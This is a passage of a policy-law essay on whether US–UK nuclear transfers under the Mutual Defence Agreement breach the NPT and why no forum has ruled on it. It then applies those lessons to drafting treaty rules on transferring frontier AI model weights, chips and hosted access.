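No court or conference has ruled on whether the MDA breaches the NPT. The treaty's Review Conferences work by consensus, so Britain and the United States can block any finding against themselves. The International Court of Justice dismissed a related case against Britain in 2016 without deciding the merits, and Britain then prevented similar cases from being brought the same way. British courts do not enforce the treaty.

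### How Review Conferences handle complaints

A government that objects to the MDA can say so at a Review Conference, where one of three main committees deals with Articles I, II and VI. The parties can then adopt a final document assessing how well states have kept their promises.

The draft rules for the 2026 Review Conference, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, required delegates to make every effort to reach consensus but allowed a vote. The president would first have to delay the vote for 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. Two-thirds of those voting could then adopt a text, provided they were also a majority of the states taking part. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) puts attendance at 130 states, so 87 votes would have been enough even if every delegation had voted. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about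 120 mostly developing countries, could plausibly have found that many.

In practice the parties rely on consensus. If they voted instead, a text adopted over British and American objections would not count as a later agreement between the parties on what the treaty means. A consensus finding would carry more legal weight, but it would require Britain to agree that it had broken the treaty.

### Objections since 1995

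Mexico raised the US–UK arrangements under Article I at the 1995 conference, which also extended the NPT indefinitely. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting* (1995) shows that Main Committee I had Articles I and II on its agenda on 21 April. Its final paper, the United Nations' *Report of Main Committee I* (1995), is dated 8 May, four days before the conference ended. The parties never agreed on a final declaration, so Mexico's objection led to no finding.

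In their advice for the Acronym Institute, Singh and Chinkin suggested that this failure was consistent with other states having accepted the American reading of Article I. The failure is weak evidence of such acceptance. The Acronym Institute's account of the conference attributes it mainly to opposing positions on disarmament, and adds that the decision on extending the treaty had drawn political attention away from the review. A declaration that failed for those reasons does not show whether the parties accepted or rejected Mexico's objection.

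Non-aligned states have also made a broader objection. One proposed text, published by the Acronym Institute, would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from "nuclear sharing for military purposes", including "among themselves". The Non-Aligned Movement's *NAM Working Paper for 2010 NPT RevCon* (2010) called on them to refrain from sharing nuclear weapons "with other states", including within military alliances. Both phrases could include Britain as a recipient. But "nuclear sharing" usually refers to NATO's arrangements for American bombs in Europe, and neither passage mentions weapon parts, nuclear material or design information.

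These governments have used broader language about other recipients. In a paper for the 2026 conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties (the movement's NPT members) called for a strict ban on transferring nuclear-related equipment, information and material to countries outside the treaty. The ban would affect India, Israel and Pakistan but not Britain, which is a party to the treaty.

The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties has been much blunter about Article VI. Its *Désarmement nucléaire* (2025) described Britain's 2021 nuclear policy as a clear case of non-compliance with the country's legal obligations under that article. The group objected to the higher warhead limit, a lower threshold for using the weapons and reduced openness about the arsenal. This is a formal accusation of breach against Britain, but it concerns British policy, not American help.

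### The 2026 conference

Governments traded many accusations at the conference in New York, which ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. *NPT News in Review* (2026), a record of the debates by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the African Group called nuclear sharing a clear violation of the NPT and the Arab Group said it contradicted the treaty's letter and spirit. Britain and many other NATO members replied that the alliance's arrangements were fully consistent with the treaty.

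China wanted NATO to abolish those arrangements, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also made this demand of nuclear-weapon states in general. China also opposed transferring weapons-grade material to non-nuclear-weapon states for military purposes, an objection that covers AUKUS but not the MDA. Reaching Critical Will's summary of the general debate, which is not presented as complete, records no objection to US–UK exchanges.

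The most serious charge against Britain under Article I came from Russia, which claimed that Britain and France were considering transferring elements of nuclear weapons to Ukraine. Ukraine is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so helping it to acquire a weapon would breach Article I's ban on assistance. Britain and Ukraine rejected the claim, which Britain called disinformation. The exchange went no further because the conference had no investigators and no power to demand documents.

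The conference broke down over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and Iran refused to accept it. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he knew there was no consensus. It was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process.

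This failure deprived the MDA's critics of a modest opportunity. Under the draft, the next conference would have held structured discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' reports on their own conduct. Other governments could have used these discussions to question Britain about the transfers, though Britain would not have had to answer in detail. The next conference is due in 2031, with preparatory meetings from 2028.

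In October an MP asked what Britain's participation had achieved. In its answer, in the UK Parliament's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (2026), the government listed its work on transparency and verification and its support for efforts "to address cases of non-compliance". Britain had joined France and Germany in objecting to Iran's election as a vice-president of the conference, citing Iran's failures to cooperate with inspectors. But the practice of deciding by consensus, which has kept Britain from being condemned over disarmament, also protected Iran from condemnation.

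### Whether silence amounts to acceptance

Defenders of the MDA can argue that other NPT parties have accepted the transfers by failing to protest for so long. Lawyers call this acquiescence. Singh and Chinkin raised the possibility themselves, quoting a 1987 comment by the legal scholar John Woodliffe that no party had publicly challenged the American reading of Article I.

In its 2018 conclusions on treaty interpretation, the International Law Commission said that a party's silence may amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for some reaction. The circumstances arguably called for one on the meaning of "nuclear weapon", because the United States published its reading in 1968, before the treaty entered into force, and the text of the MDA was already public. A government that thought Article I banned supplying Britain with warhead parts had good reason to say so then. Mexico objected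 25 years after the treaty took effect, which is late to contest a settled reading.

The argument is much weaker for particular shipments, because other governments could not have accepted transfers they did not know about. The Ministry of Defence released its count of 955 parts only in 2024 and did not identify any of them. If one of those shipments had contained a complete weapon in pieces, other governments' earlier silence about the MDA would not excuse it.

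Other parties have not been similarly silent on Article VI. Non-aligned states have accused Britain by name, and dozens of delegations complained in 2026 about the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm. Few of those complaints concern transfers, but Britain cannot argue that other parties have accepted its disarmament record.

Hood notes that many parties regard NATO's arrangements for stationing nuclear weapons in non-nuclear-weapon states and training their forces as a "transfer" under Articles I and II. They have protested repeatedly against these arrangements but have hardly mentioned the MDA. This may only mean that they have more urgent concerns, but it gives some support to the view that they do not consider help for Britain a breach of Article I.

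### The Marshall Islands' case against Britain

The Marshall Islands came closest to getting a ruling on Britain's compliance with Article VI. The United States detonated 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, while administering the islands for the United Nations. In April 2014 the islands' government filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed countries.

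The court needs the consent of both sides, and only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted its jurisdiction in advance. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so Britain was the only one of the three that the Marshall Islands could accuse of breaching the treaty itself.

The islands' written argument, the International Court of Justice's *Memorial of the Marshall Islands*, made three claims.

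1. Britain was in continuing breach of Article VI because it had not pursued negotiations in good faith to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament.

2. Britain was breaching the same duties under customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

3. Britain was failing to perform its international obligations in good faith.

None of these claims relied on Article I or treated American help as a breach in itself. The annexed evidence of US–UK cooperation includes the letters published with the Polaris Sales Agreement, under which Britain obtains its missiles, and a 2011 newspaper report headlined "Trident more effective with US arming device, tests suggest". The islands used American help much as Singh and Chinkin had, as a sign of what Britain intended, so they could have won without the court deciding whether the transfers were lawful.

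On 5 October 2016 the court upheld Britain's objection that the two countries had had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed the case, so it never ruled on those claims. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. The majority held that a dispute could exist only if Britain had been aware, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views, and found that the Marshall Islands had not shown this.

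The Marshall Islands had cited two of its own statements at international meetings. In the second, made in Mexico in February 2014, it said that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority found this too general because it did not specify what Britain had done wrong. The majority also noted that Britain had not attended the meeting.

This was a demanding test. The Marshall Islands had accused every nuclear-armed state of breaking the law, and Britain knew that it was one of them. The two governments disagreed by the time they argued the case, but the majority held that the lawsuit itself could not create the required dispute. The ruling did not clear Britain of breaching Article VI. Another government could have met the test by sending Britain a detailed letter of complaint and waiting for a reply before filing a new case.

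Britain removed that option in February 2017 by changing the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. It now excludes any claim connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented and are taking part in the case. None of the four accepts the court's general jurisdiction. The exclusion covers claims about the MDA. Britain's duties under the NPT are unchanged, but other governments can no longer sue over them without Britain's agreement.

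### Why British courts do not enforce the treaty

In Britain, ministers make treaties but only Parliament can change domestic law, so a treaty gives nobody rights in a British court until Parliament passes an Act putting it into effect. Singh and Chinkin cite the House of Lords' 2002 decision in *R v Lyons*. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled that the defendants in a share-dealing fraud had an unfair trial, but the Lords refused to quash their convictions because an Act of Parliament had allowed the evidence that made the trial unfair.

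British courts cannot enforce a treaty that Parliament has not enacted into law. This rule prevents ministers from making law by signing an agreement with another government, but it also means that they can break such a treaty without a British court stopping them. Parliament has not enacted Article I or Article VI of the NPT, so a campaign group could not ask a judge to halt the transfers for breaching either article.

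Courts sometimes use a treaty to interpret an unclear statute, but they are reluctant to rule on an international text when no question of domestic law depends on it. In 2002 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament asked the High Court to declare that a Security Council resolution did not authorise war with Iraq. The judges refused to interpret the resolution, partly for this reason. A request for a declaration on Article VI would face the same difficulty.

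A complaint is no more likely to succeed in American courts. The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in US federal court, and in 2017 an appeals court held that judges could not enforce Article VI without further legislation.

### What a complainant would need

Standing should be the easiest requirement for a government to meet, because every NPT party has promised the others to keep the treaty. In 2012 the International Court of Justice let Belgium sue Senegal under the Convention against Torture without showing special injury. A non-nuclear-weapon state could argue that it has a similar interest in compliance with Articles I and VI. Campaign groups and individuals cannot bring cases before the court.

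Suing Britain under Article I at the International Court of Justice would be difficult even if Britain consented. The article binds the state that makes a transfer, not the one that receives it. A complaint about parts sent to Britain would therefore be mainly a complaint against the United States, which withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The court will not decide a case if it must first rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party to the case. The MDA gives outsiders no forum either, because it leaves disagreements to consultation between the two governments. Both governments can also veto action in the UN Security Council.

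The most realistic route is an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly can request one without British or American consent, as it did for the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. In 2019 the court answered the Assembly's questions about the Chagos Islands even though Britain objected that they concerned a dispute it had not agreed to litigate. An opinion would not bind either country, but it could settle some of the legal argument if the Assembly asked specifically about transfers between nuclear-weapon states. If the Assembly asked about disarmament in general, the answer would probably be too broad to do this, as in 1996.

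An Article I complaint would depend on what the shipments contained, and the International Court of Justice has little power to find out. It can ask a government for documents but can only take formal note of a refusal. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court declined to draw conclusions against it from the refusal. An Article VI complaint would be easier to prove, because Britain's warhead limit, spending plans and record in disarmament talks are largely public.

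Critics of the MDA want unlawful transfers to stop without ending the NPT, so for a claim under Article I, the rules of state responsibility would serve them better than material breach. In its Article VI claim, the Marshall Islands instead asked for an order that Britain take the steps needed to comply within a year, including starting negotiations if necessary. Britain could obey such an order and still receive American parts and material while the talks lasted.

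## Drafting rules for privileged AI transfers

An AI agreement could follow the NPT's pattern, with most states giving up frontier AI models (the most capable ones) while a few keep them and supply chosen allies. If the drafters copied Article I, a privileged ally could receive everything it needed to build a frontier model, though not the finished model itself. Drafters can avoid this by writing a separate rule for each thing a state might supply. They can also include the expiry dates, public reports and dispute procedure that the nuclear arrangements lack.

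No agreement on privileged AI transfers exists, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published a detailed draft of a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. American export rules also provide some practical evidence, although one government writes them and can change them alone. The terms of the draft and the rules come from the named sources, but the comparisons with the Mutual Defence Agreement, and the recommendations based on them, are inferences.

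### Article I rewritten for AI

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run the model. Suppose an agreement divides its members into privileged and restricted states and gives each privileged state two duties modelled on Article I.

1. It must not transfer the weights of a frontier model, or control over them, to any recipient, directly or indirectly.

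2. It must not help, encourage or induce a restricted state to train or otherwise acquire a frontier model.

This clause is only an illustration. The table shows what it would let a privileged state supply.

| Item | Ban on transferring weights | Ban on help, if a privileged ally receives it | Ban on help, if a restricted state receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Breach | Does not apply | Breach |
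| Partly trained weights | Unclear | Does not apply | Breach |
| Training methods and code | No breach | Does not apply | Breach |
| Chips | No breach | Does not apply | Breach if supplied for training a frontier model |
| Hosted access (using the model over a network) | No breach | Does not apply | Breach only if it helps the state train or acquire a frontier model |

The clause would stop the supplier from delivering the model file, but the ally could still use the supplier's best model, learn how the supplier trained it and buy the chips to train another. With enough data, electricity and engineers, the ally could then build an equivalent.

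Partly trained weights raise the same problem as a warhead sent in pieces. A supplier could stop training just below the threshold for a "frontier" model and let its ally finish the training. The word "indirectly" might cover this, but a numerical limit would be clearer. The agreement could, for example, treat weights as frontier weights once their training had used a tenth of the computing that defines a frontier model.

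Hosted access keeps the weights on the supplier's computers, so it probably transfers neither the weights nor control over them. It still gives the ally most of the model's benefits. The closest nuclear equivalent is an American promise to defend an ally, which also depends on the supplier's continued goodwill.

That goodwill can disappear quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, which would include citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not practically sort the users of a shared service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let more than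 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

An ally that had lost access in this way would have good reason to want its own frontier model. The illustrative clause would let the supplier help it train one. A ban on transferring weights could therefore lead to more independent frontier programmes among the privileged states.

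Rented computing creates a similar gap for restricted states, because a company that cannot import advanced chips may be able to use them remotely in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule from November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold in a technical unit of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The MIRI draft would be much stricter, requiring inspectors to monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, whoever used it.

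Scher and colleagues quote Article I of the NPT in full and conclude that their agreement needs stronger terms, because a single state building superintelligence would endanger everyone. Their draft bans all members, including the United States and China, from training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. It also forbids members to help anyone, including allies, with prohibited research, whether by funding, teaching or publishing it or by supplying chips.

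This is the simplest way to close the gap in Article I, but it requires the leading states to give up their privilege. The choices below matter if the agreement lets them keep it.

### What to restrict

The NPT's negotiators could leave "nuclear weapon" undefined because most governments roughly understood what a warhead was. "Frontier model" has no settled meaning, but drafters could define it by the amount of computing used in training, by tests of what a model can do, or by a list of named models.

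Computing is the easiest quantity to measure, and officials can estimate it before training begins. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Their report cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a state could match a model two years later with a ninth of the original computing, and a threshold set at the original level would not cover the new model. Faster progress would make the threshold outdated sooner.

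An American rule from January 2025 used a definition that could adjust as downloadable AI models improved. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted models whose weights anyone could download and any private model less powerful than the best of those. Withholding a model from a rival achieves little if the rival can get one just as good for free. The weakness is that any developer in the world could shrink the restricted category by publishing a strong model. The US government never enforced the rule, and according to Morrison Foerster's guide, the November 2026 rule abolished the earlier rule's export category for weights.

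The June order took the third approach and named two models. A list leaves little doubt about what it covers, but officials can add a model only after they learn that it exists. A company might also avoid the list by retraining a model slightly and giving it a new name.

The best option is probably to require testing above a computing threshold and to base any restrictions on the results. A technical body would need the power to lower the threshold as training methods improved. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the computing limits immediately for security reasons. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. States may reasonably dislike agreeing to a limit that others can tighten, but a fixed limit would soon have little effect.

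Drafters who define "frontier model" still have to cover everything else in the table. Under the MIRI draft, members can normally sell one another chips, but they need the agreement of the whole Executive Council to sell chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues explain the stricter rule for equipment by noting that chips are useful for only a few years, while a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave.

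The same reasoning suggests stricter rules for training methods than for chips, because knowledge does not wear out and the supplier cannot take it back. The MDA instead set an expiry date for parts and materials but not for design information. An AI agreement could ban transfers of finished and partly trained weights, require approval for each transfer of methods or chip-making equipment, and allow chips and hosted access under supervision. Methods would be the hardest to police, since an engineer can remember many of them.

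### Who counts as privileged

The NPT used a cutoff date to close its privileged class of states. The date makes clear which states qualify, and no state can gain the status by racing to build a weapon afterwards. It also rewards the states that moved first, for as long as the treaty lasts.

A test based on achievement, like the "substantial progress" that American law required in 1958, would be worse because it would encourage states to build frontier models to qualify.

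The supplier could choose which countries get privileged access, as the United States did in its January 2025 rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* lists the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain and Japan, in the top tier, which faced few restrictions. Organisations in the middle tier could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and those in the bottom tier could import none. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before it was due to take effect, according to Kharon.

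American policy has kept changing since then. In January 2026 the government replaced its presumption against selling some high-end AI chips to China with case-by-case review (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In November it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a higher than normal risk that buyers would divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

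This flexibility is useful against smuggling because a government can respond within months. But it is a poor basis for a treaty, since a state that cannot tell whether it will be trusted next year has little reason to accept lasting restrictions in return.

The MIRI draft offers a better incentive, because any state that joins can buy and use monitored chips, which outsiders normally cannot. But its members do not have equal power. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10^22 operations, wherever it takes place, and the two countries start with sole control of the Executive Council.

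An agreement with privileged transfers could leave the privileged class open to new states that accept restraint. A state might qualify by accepting inspections, protecting weights to an agreed standard and passing nothing on without permission. Other members should have a say in admission alongside the supplier. The main argument against an open class is that each new member adds a place from which weights could leak. The agreement could reduce this risk by giving new members hosted access first.

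Drafters would also have to decide how to treat companies. The November rule exempts chips going to American-headquartered companies in the five countries if the companies meet reporting requirements. A treaty that listed only states would leave unclear whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counted as privileged.

### Consent before passing technology on

Drafters of AI transfer agreements could largely copy Article VII of the MDA. In the UK Government text of the 2024 amendment, the article bars each country from passing what it receives to another country or an international organisation unless the supplier authorises the transfer and confirms that its own laws allow it. A supplier that keeps this control will be more willing to share.

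The rule protects the supplier but not the other parties to the NPT, because the United States and Britain can agree between themselves to share something with a third country. An AI agreement could also require the two countries to notify every member and get a technical body's approval. The MIRI draft already requires similar steps for chips, with 14 days' notice and approval for each transfer. Such requirements would slow cooperation between allies and reveal some of it to rivals, so they make most sense for weights, methods and large shipments of chips.

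An exception in Article VII allows a country that has mixed supplied nuclear material with its own to pass some on, provided that it keeps an equivalent amount. The same exception would be disastrous for AI weights, because a country that copies a file always keeps the original, so the exception would allow unlimited copying.

The consent rule should also cover what the recipient makes from what it receives. An ally could train a new model on the outputs of a shared one, then argue that the new model was entirely its own. The MDA deals with a similar problem by requiring both governments to review publications that use information "derived from" what they have shared. It also gives the supplier rights, in its own country, to inventions that the recipient makes using shared information.

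An AI agreement could require an ally to get the supplier's consent before passing on any model trained from shared weights or largely on a shared model's outputs. Proving where a model came from might be difficult, and a broad rule could give the supplier power over much of its ally's AI industry. Limiting the rule to frontier models would keep that power within reasonable limits.

Later buyers need to be bound too. Morrison Foerster's guide says the November chip rule covers resales and changes of use after the original export, even if the current holder had no part in it. The MIRI draft is looser about models. Its article on official testing lets members see models they did not train only if the owner grants access. The owner may be a company, so a drafter who wanted governments to control the sharing of weights would have to add a separate rule.

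### Expiry and review dates

If governments cannot agree, privileges continue after a failed review but end at an expiry date. The NPT has only reviews, and the US and UK removed the MDA's only expiry date in 2024.

The risk of accidentally cutting off supplies matters less for AI than for submarines, because chips become obsolete within a few years and companies release new models every few months.

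The agreement could therefore be permanent while each privilege was temporary. Permission to supply an ally might last two years and lapse unless the supplier renewed it publicly, with a short grace period in case a legislature was late. Expiry would end hosted access and future shipments but would not recover weights or methods already delivered, which is another reason to prefer hosted access.

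Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they propose a review conference every three years. All members could attend, but only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, and other members could only make recommendations. Three years is a long time to leave the technical limits unchanged. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the computing needed for a given capability falls 27-fold between conferences. The draft sensibly leaves those limits to its technical body, which can change them between conferences.

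### Public reporting

Britain has released a count of the weapon parts it received without saying what they were. An AI agreement could do better by requiring each supplier to publish an annual account of its privileged transfers. Each entry would give the recipient, the kind of item and the quantity, such as how many chips were supplied or how many organisations were given hosted access. The account would not need to describe training methods or name individual users.

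British governments once argued that even plutonium totals could be revealing. A rival could likewise use chip totals to estimate an ally's capacity. Publishing the figures in broad bands after a year's delay would reduce this risk. Inspectors could receive the exact figures in confidence.

AI companies currently report privileged access mainly to governments. In June 2026 OpenAI, another American AI company, limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, and gave the authorities the partners' details. The public learned from an unnamed source how many organisations could use Mythos 5, as the South China Morning Post report shows.

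The MIRI draft also relies on confidential reporting. Members would update a register of their larger chip clusters every 90 days and send it to the technical body, which would pass everything it received to the United States and China. The body's head could release detailed information to other members or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. That is a very high bar for routine reporting, and a restricted state asked to trust a privileged transfer would need more information than it allows.

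### A duty on the privileged states

Article VI of the NPT imposes few measurable obligations. Drafters of an AI agreement could instead set a limit on the privileged states' own training runs, or require those states to accept the same inspections as everyone else. They could also guarantee restricted states a certain amount of hosted access, much as the NPT provides for help with civil nuclear energy.

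The MIRI draft applies the same training limit to every member, but lets the technical body authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. If the two countries used these exceptions generously for their own projects and blocked others', they could recreate a privileged class without changing the treaty.

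A strict duty might keep the leading states out, particularly if they feared that a country outside the agreement would overtake them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend that states use AI to strengthen their economies and militaries while keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors. A government following this advice would find it hard to accept a limit on its own progress. It might also see less need for a bargain, since the strategy's non-proliferation measures target rogue actors, not most of the world.

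If the privileged states accepted a duty, the agreement should make their right to supply allies depend on fulfilling it. A supplier that exceeded its training limit or refused an inspection would have to stop privileged transfers until it complied. The NPT has no such link between transfers and disarmament. An ally would suffer for its supplier's conduct, but it would also have a strong reason to press the supplier to comply. Britain has never had such a reason under the MDA.

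### Somewhere to take a complaint

The MIRI draft gives complainants a much clearer procedure than the NPT, under which no body has ruled on the MDA.

1. A member raises a concern with the other state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

2. If this does not settle the matter, the member can ask the Executive Council to help resolve it, and can request an inspection.

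3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

The speed is impressive, but the Council generally acts by consensus. While the United States and China are its only members, either could probably block a finding against itself or an ally. This would reproduce the main weakness of the Review Conferences.

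Drafters could bar both the supplier and the recipient from voting on a complaint about a transfer between them. They could also let inspectors publish a conclusion even if members could not agree on a penalty. The leading states would probably resist both ideas. They would also worry, with some reason, that a body holding records of their best models would attract spies.

They may still want a credible forum for their own protection. Britain has faced little more than criticism over disputed nuclear transfers, but a disputed AI transfer could provoke sabotage or an attack. The MIRI draft would allow members, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military strikes against a state that was developing superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Under either arrangement, a government might mistake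 a large but lawful shipment of chips to an ally for part of such an effort. Inspectors who could quickly confirm what the chips were for would make that mistake less likely.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Giving away a warhead moves it from one country's stockpile to another's, and inspectors can in principle count both. Model weights can be copied, so the giver still has them and the recipient can make more copies. A right to demand the weights back, like the American right over Australia's submarine reactors, would be nearly worthless because nobody could confirm that the recipient had deleted every copy.

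Theft and publication also matter more because weights can be copied. A thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. A ban on deliberate transfers would therefore also need a duty to keep weights secure. Publishing weights amounts to transferring them to everyone, and the ban should cover it expressly. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded their proposed training limit by mid-2025, and thought it infeasible to stop people from using those whose weights were public. Their draft instead restricts large-scale further training of those public models.

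The NPT also deals with weapons that governments own, whereas companies hold the weights of most frontier models. These companies serve customers in many countries from the same computers, which is why an order about foreigners also shut Americans out of Fable 5. States in an AI agreement would need legal powers over companies that a warhead treaty hardly requires. Scher and colleagues note that American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export. A company could therefore breach a transfer ban by sharing technology with foreign staff in its own office, unless the agreement specified whether nationality, employer or location mattered.

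The greatest difficulty for a two-class agreement is that AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test. The NPT could divide states by a test date because a nuclear explosion is a distinct event that other countries can probably detect. AI models improve gradually, different tests can rank them differently, and a developer can cross a computing threshold without anyone outside noticing. A cut-off date would have to rely on governments' own declarations or a political choice about whom to include.

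Any such choice would also become outdated. The bomb that qualified Britain in 1952 would still be a nuclear weapon today, but a frontier model may be ordinary within a couple of years. A privileged state could fall behind and keep its status, while a restricted state reached the old frontier with a fraction of the computing it first required. If an AI agreement fixed its two classes permanently, they would soon no longer match what states could do.
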